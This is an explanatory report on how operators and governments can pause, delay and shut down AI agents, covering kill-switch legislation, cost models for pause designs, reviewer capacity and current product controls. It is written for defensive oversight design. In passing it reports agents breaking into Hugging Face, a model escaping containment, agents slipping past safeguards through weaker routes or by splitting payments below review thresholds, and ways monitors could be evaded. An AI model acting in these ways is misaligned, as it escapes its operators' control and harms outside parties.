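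In South Korea, the head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Spreading this power across agencies could cause confusion in an emergency. The responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so an agency might request a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

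None of the forty instruments fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop or when a system may restart. Perez found a similar gap in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which cover when to delay development or release but don't commit the companies to being able to stop a model that is already running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law designed for stopping AI systems. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to stop those models from producing output, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the models down entirely.

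A proposed US House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). One ground for an order would be unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports. Another would be a loss of control, which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. A broad reading of that phrase might cover much smaller incidents, including a user tricking a model into writing attack code.

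Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a certain size, and that a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines could equal a year's revenue from the model. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model and records of its activity, which investigators would need.

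The House referred the bill to a subcommittee. In late November, Lieu, who had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, the bill's sponsors will have to start again.

### Should governments have the power to stop AI?

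Companies have reasons to keep a faulty system running, and doing so may harm outsiders. OpenAI restarted its tests after an internal service crashed, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision to restart. A public authority could act for people who have no contract with the provider. It could also order several companies to stop at once, which matters when one company runs the agent's program and another runs its model.

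A further argument is that governments will intervene even without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to take a model offline for a good reason, but that the researchers had merely asked Fable 5 to fix some code.

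The main practical objection is that one false stop can interrupt every operator that uses a model, including hospitals and power companies. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials may also have to judge technical evidence quickly, with help from companies that compete with the one they are investigating.

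Governments can also use the power as leverage. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The label doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation, and other companies had independently raised security concerns. But a provider that knows officials can shut off its main product has a reason to give way in unrelated disputes. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

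A legal duty to build a shutdown mechanism also creates a target for attackers. A criminal who could impersonate the Department of Homeland Security might trick a provider into cutting off thousands of operators. The provider would need to verify a shutdown order through a channel agreed beforehand, just as an agent's program needs to verify its operator's signature.

A narrow public power seems easier to justify than none, because officials can already stop a model without publishing their evidence, as they did with the June order. But the AI Kill Switch Act might not stop them from using export controls again. A more direct safeguard would be an expiry date on every emergency order, with a court deciding whether to extend it. A three-day limit in June would have required the government to defend its evidence by June 15, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

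## Comparing designs for pausing and delaying AI agents

An operator can give one person a switch, share the power among a council, write a rule that stops the agent automatically, delay the agent's most dangerous actions, or combine several of these. No design is best on all four measures.

| Design | Speed | Disruption | Exposure to attack | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operator switch | Minutes if the person is watching, hours if not | High if it stops everything | One stolen login can forge a stop, and one absent person can cause a missed stop | One person decides |
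| Council | Usually an hour or more | High if it stops everything, but with few false stops | An attacker must steal or disable several keys | A few people, who can check one another |
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Low for each narrow pause, but false stops add up | Anyone who can imitate the warning sign can provoke a stop | Whoever sets the threshold |
| Delay on chosen actions | Prevents the harm if someone cancels in time | Slows every action it covers | An attacker can look for an uncovered route or flood the reviewers | Whoever can cancel or exempt an action |
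| Layered design | Seconds for expected faults, minutes for others | Low at first, higher if the pause has to widen | More parts to misconfigure, but no single key gives full control | Several people with different powers |

In the layered design, an automatic rule pauses one agent or function, and a person on duty can pause others. Two people must agree to a restart, and irreversible actions wait for a check.

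The council's speed in the table is based on Elem and Talmon's blockchain cases, which had a median of 60 to 90 minutes. Nobody has compared the five designs on AI agents, so most of the table is a judgement based on financial cases and tests of single controls.

### Putting a price on each design

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for choosing between emergency powers:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over all incident types, of probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption).

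Holding the power to pause an agent reduces trust even if the power is never used. Elem and Talmon warn that designers cannot confidently measure either disruption or this loss of trust.

The formula leaves out false stops, and it has no separate term for stolen keys. Both matter for AI agents, so two terms need adding that do not appear in the original:

\+ false stops per year × disruption per false stop + yearly chance of key capture × loss from capture.

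An invented example shows how the terms trade off. An operator's agents earn $500 a minute, and two incidents a year each cause $1,000 of damage a minute until stopped. A pause lasts two hours, so stopping every agent costs $60,000 and stopping one-twelfth of them costs $5,000. The single key has a 5% yearly chance of capture and the council's keys a 0.5% chance, with $1 million at stake. An attacker who captures the automatic rule can only cause a narrow pause. The standing cost is zero because the agents belong to the operator and no outside users have to trust the operator.

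| Yearly cost | Single key, stops everything | Council, stops everything | Automatic narrow pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 5 minutes | 75 minutes | 1 minute |
| Damage in two incidents | $10,000 | $150,000 | $2,000 |
| Disruption in two incidents | $120,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| False stops | none | none | $100,000 (20 stops) |
| Expected capture loss | $50,000 | $5,000 | $600 |
| Total | $180,000 | $275,000 | $112,600 |

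The automatic pause is cheapest here, but false stops make up most of its cost. If there are more than about 33 false stops a year, or one every eleven days, the single key is cheaper. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents that traded like Gemini would have reached 33 false stops in 14 hours.

The council costs more than the single key because it is slow. If the damage were less than about $320 a minute, the council would cost less, because its lower risk of capture would outweigh the delay. A council therefore suits harms that build up slowly, such as those from an agent that gives customers slightly wrong advice.

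The example also assumes that the automatic rule catches every incident. If it misses one in ten and a missed incident runs for a day, each miss costs $1.44 million and the rule's expected yearly total rises to $399,400. Adding a person who can pause everything within 30 minutes cuts the total to $132,400, even with a 5% chance that someone steals the person's login and causes a needless shutdown. The main argument for layers is that the rule handles common faults cheaply, while the person limits the cost of the rare fault that nobody wrote a rule for.

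### Separate keys to pause, restart and change the rules

Most of the single key's capture loss comes from assuming that a thief could use it to do $1 million of harm. If the key could only pause the agents, a thief could cause a $60,000 interruption, and the expected loss would fall from $50,000 to $3,000 a year. Separating the keys would therefore save the operator $47,000 a year in expected losses without slowing the response.

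Trail of Bits recommends at least four roles for blockchain projects. The role that can replace the software needs the most signatures and the longest delay, and the role that changes everyday settings needs a medium number of both. The pausing role needs few signatures and no delay. A fourth role can only cancel changes that are waiting. An operator of AI agents could divide its permissions in much the same way:

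| Permission | People needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an agent | One person on duty | None |
| Cancel a waiting action | One reviewer | None |
| Restart an agent | Two, including someone who has examined the fault | None |
| Loosen limits, or change instructions or credentials | Two | One day |

The case for separate keys is based on real thefts, especially the one at Drift, where thieves used captured administrator powers to switch off the withdrawal limits. But nobody has measured how much separation reduces losses, and it doesn't help if one laptop holds all the logins. Trail of Bits also warns that extra roles and delays create more places for mistakes. A small business might have only one person awake when an agent needs restarting, so the agent would stay stopped until morning, which usually costs the business less than a hurried restart.

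### Narrow scope first

A narrow pause interrupts less work, but it may miss the source of the harm. Suppose the operator in the example first pauses one-twelfth of its agents, waits ten minutes to see whether the damage stops, and pauses the rest if it does not. If the narrow pause works with probability *p*, the expected cost from that point is

$5,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($10,000 + $60,000).

Pausing everything at once costs $60,000, so starting with a narrow pause is worthwhile if *p* is above about 21%. If the damage were $10,000 a minute, *p* would have to be above about 66%. An operator should therefore start with a narrow pause for ordinary faults and pause everything when damage is mounting quickly and its source is unclear.

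A broad stop can also come first and give operators time to design a narrow one. The Flow blockchain had to work this way in December 2025, when an attacker created counterfeit tokens and took about $3.9 million. The network's validators halted everything. Once they knew which accounts were involved, Elem and Talmon report, the recovery restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000.

Elem and Talmon's comparison of narrow and broad interventions is the direct evidence for narrow scope, but it covers only blockchains, where every account has an address. An operator can pause one agent only if it has already given each agent its own identity and credentials. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI lacked a complete list of what was running, so it could not have relied on a narrow stop.

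Elem and Talmon suggest estimating disruption from the share of the system that stops and the value it handles per minute, adjusted for how strongly its users dislike intervention. An operator should multiply this estimate by the expected length of the pause in minutes. Otherwise, the operator will underrate the advantage of stopping a smaller share of the system.

### Pauses that expire

An expiry date on a pause limits how long a careless or hostile keyholder can keep a system down, but it may also let a harmful agent restart before anyone has repaired it.

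Suppose a 12-hour pause begins at 6 pm on a Friday. The agents restart at 6 am on Saturday, and nobody looks at them until 9 am. If the fault is gone, the early restart earns $90,000 at the example's rates. If it is still there, the agents do $180,000 of damage. The early restart pays only if the chance that the fault remains is below one in three, and few operators could be that confident about a fault nobody has examined.

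When an operator pauses its own agents, they should stay stopped until someone restarts them, because most of the harm from an overlong pause falls on the operator, who can end it at any time. The case for letting a pause expire automatically is much stronger when an outsider, such as a provider or government, imposes it, because the operator can't lift it and the outsider may have little reason to hurry.

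A time limit on an outsider's pause order can protect the operator without restarting the agent automatically. When the order expires, the operator regains the right to restart the agent, but someone still has to examine it and give the command. If stopping an agent would itself be dangerous, for example because it passes on alarms from hospital patients, people or a simpler program should take over its work during the pause.

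The power to pause can also expire. Elem and Talmon recommend that councils seek regular reauthorisation, so that temporary powers do not become permanent. Balancer's experience is evidence against a fixed end date, because its power to pause the older pools expired before anyone found the fault. An operator's power to stop its own agents should never expire. The operator could still review each year who holds that power and replace people who have left. If it misses a review, it should receive a reminder, and the switch should keep working.

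Balancer is the only one of these cases that tested expiry in practice. The rest of the argument for expiry is by analogy with Lido's committee and with emergency powers in government.

### Delays for irreversible actions

A delay on every action would make most agents useless, and few actions need one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million requests that agents made through the company's public interface, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified the requests, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of them came from software engineering, where people can undo many mistakes, so the irreversible share could be far higher for an agent that mainly emails customers.

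The number of reviewers an operator needs is at least

*N* × *s* × *t* / *c*,

where *N* is the number of actions a day, *s* the share that waits for review, *t* the minutes each review takes and *c* the minutes of careful review one person can do in a day. Suppose 200 agents take 500 actions each, a review takes three minutes, and a reviewer can concentrate for five hours. Reviewing all 100,000 actions would take 1,000 people. Reviewing 0.8% of them would take eight. If 20% were irreversible, the operator would need 200 people and would have to rely mainly on automatic checks.

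Eight reviewers would still be too few in practice, because the number of actions varies from day to day and the team would have no spare time to clear a backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, sets a fixed cap on daily review time and tracks the work left over. If *Q* is today's backlog, *A* the new work and *K* the cap, tomorrow's backlog is

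max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*).

With seven reviewers, the team can check 700 actions a day, but 800 arrive. The backlog grows by 100 a day and after a week reaches 700, a full day's work. From then on, a 24-hour delay ends before anyone has looked at the action. If delayed actions go ahead by default, the delay no longer protects anyone, although the operator still has to pay the reviewers and wait for each action. If delayed actions need approval, the wait keeps growing.

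Reviewers may hide this problem by hurrying. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a longer queue gives reviewers more reason to save time, so they check fewer of the AI's outputs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that referring more of an agent's actions to a person reduces safety past a certain point, because each referral tires the reviewer.

The same paper gives a reason to choose which actions to pause or delay by whether someone can undo them rather than whether they seem risky. Its reviewers labelled 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately on which were risky, with an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement. It is easier to determine in advance whether the operator can recall a payment.

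"Irreversible" needs a broad definition. An agent can undo a price change in a second, but customers may already have bought at the wrong price. Reid and colleagues would also have people review actions that have a large impact, affect outsiders or are new to the system. They recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each one. When the load exceeds the cap, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

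Reviewing whole plans could reduce the load further. In Anthropic's data, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Hyrax. People may reject more plans because plans contain more to disagree with, but the 39% rejection rate makes it unlikely that they are approving plans automatically. If the 800 daily actions came in groups of ten and each plan took ten minutes to review, three reviewers could handle them. The program would then have to block any action that did not match the approved plan.

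The evidence on tired reviewers comes from the use of AI agents. The case for a delay relies more on an analogy with timelocks, which helped only when someone was watching the queue of pending transactions.

### No weaker way around

The rule against weaker bypasses has the best support because cases from both fields back it. The thieves at Beanstalk and Sonic and the agent at PocketOS all got past a safeguard through a less protected route.

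To find routes around a delay, an operator can start with a harmful action, such as deleting customer records, list every login, program and outside service that can perform it, and apply the same delay to each. The list goes out of date whenever someone connects a new tool, so connecting a tool should count as a change to the rules.

Emergencies like Compound's create pressure to make exceptions to delays. A safe compromise is an emergency route that can only pause an agent or remove a permission.

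An operator that lets a committee overrule its safeguards should also check how many members control the committee's decisions. In the blockchain organisations that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the largest delegate typically held 42% of the delegated votes.

Claude Code's auto mode may have a fallback that is weaker than its main check. A classifier blocks dangerous actions without asking the user, but if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the program eventually shows the user a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Human testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did, so an agent that keeps trying could get a blocked action sent to the weaker check. However, people may pay more attention to a rare prompt than to a routine one, particularly if it says the classifier has already refused the action several times.

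### Whether agents should know their thresholds

Telling an agent its limits can help it plan, but it can also lead the agent to rush or avoid review. An agent told it has $200 to spend can choose a cheaper supplier at the start, so it doesn't run out of money halfway through an order. It could also rush as it nears the limit, as some models did when they received a budget warning in Biyani and colleagues' test. An agent told that payments of $1,000 or more are reviewed could split a $5,000 payment into six smaller ones to stay below that threshold.

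Whether an agent should know its threshold probably depends on what the threshold does. If the program blocks spending beyond a fixed budget, the agent can safely know the limit, because it gains little by rushing. Knowing the limit also helps it plan. The program should reserve part of the budget for saving work and closing unfinished transactions, so that reaching the limit does less damage.

An agent has less need to know the exact level at which a monitor treats its behaviour as suspicious, because that knowledge would mainly help it, or someone who had hijacked it, stay just below that level. Since repeated stops can reveal a fixed level, the operator could vary it at random, for example by drawing a new review threshold between $800 and $1,000 for each payment. A $900 payment would then have a 50% chance of review, and no amount in that range would be certain to avoid it. The operator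 would still need a daily limit on total payments to catch many small ones.

Unlike the agent, staff need to know the thresholds to run the system, and customers need to know when the operator might cancel their orders. Elem and Talmon advise blockchain communities to publish, before any incident, their criteria for intervening, so that everyone can judge a decision against the same standard. An operator can publish the grounds for a stop without revealing the monitor's settings.

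Most of this rests on analogy and reasoning. Studies of share markets disagree about how strongly a known threshold attracts prices. The test of budget warnings did not compare agents that knew their limit from the start with agents that didn't, but an operator could run that comparison cheaply on its own tasks.

### Drills and published logs

A stop mechanism may sit unused for months, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until an emergency. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026 after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

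A few successful drills are weak evidence that a pause switch is reliable. If a switch works ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 successes in a row. Automatic tests on a copy of the system can run every night, so the rarer drills with people can focus on whether staff notice the alarm, have a working login and feel free to use the switch.

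Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers as well, by slipping known errors into the requests they approve. The operator would compare how many of these errors reviewers catch on a busy day with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference shows how much protection is lost to the workload. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when.

Every stop, real or practice, should leave a record of when the first alert came, who acted, what stopped, what kept running and who approved the restart. Without these records, the numbers in the cost formula have to be guessed. The records also make misuse easier to detect and would help researchers such as Elem and Talmon, who could verify fewer than half of the interventions they found. Some will probably object that published logs help attackers and embarrass the company. Publishing the logs after a delay, without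 the monitor's exact settings, would address much of the concern about attackers.

Switches and people have both failed in real incidents, which is direct evidence for running drills. The benefit of publishing logs is harder to establish, because the evidence comes mainly from financial regulation, where official findings on Knight Capital and Citigroup let other firms learn from those two firms' mistakes.

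### What agent products do now

Agent products are moving from manual approval of each action towards automatic checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this change for individual and team plans in August 2026. Hyrax reports that large organisations still have to switch auto mode on. Anthropic says its automatic checks matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, and that companies using them complete about 25% more code changes. The 25% figure may partly reflect differences between the companies that chose to switch and those that didn't.

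Users had begun to make this change themselves. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people new to Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they were still watching, although users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and sometimes because the agent was slow.

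The coding agent Cursor sends only a small share of its actions to a classifier that allows or blocks them. Lists of permitted commands cover many of the others, and some run in a sandbox, an isolated area where they can do little harm. Cursor's engineers tested the classifier by giving it the same case repeatedly. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they concluded that their rules were unclear and rewrote them. An operator can use this test on any automatic trigger before relying on it.

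OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, give control to a single user, who chooses what the agent may do alone and can pause it at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). Purchases have a stricter check. The payment network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after the user reviews the items and total and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The agent never receives the real card details, so it can't use them to skip the check.

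This works well while purchases are rare. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Such limits would reduce the number of reviews, but they would have to cover total spending as well as single purchases.

Other companies also stop these agents. United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon blocks them from buying on its site. Some websites block agents by accident, and fraud systems may reject purchases the user has approved. An agent's operator can't correct these mistakes alone, so OpenAI has published guidance for businesses and is working with fraud-detection firms.

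OpenAI now has a central mechanism, Control Room, for stopping models in its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A monitor sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop, and the computers running the model reject that job's next request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The delay occurs because those computers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 70 more actions in 35 seconds.

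If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it recovers. This prevents an agent from escaping a stop by disabling the system, but one technical fault could also halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. The company can accept that risk because an outage mainly delays its own work. A provider that applied the same rule to its customers' agents would need a backup for Control Room, because each false stop would disrupt hospitals and businesses.
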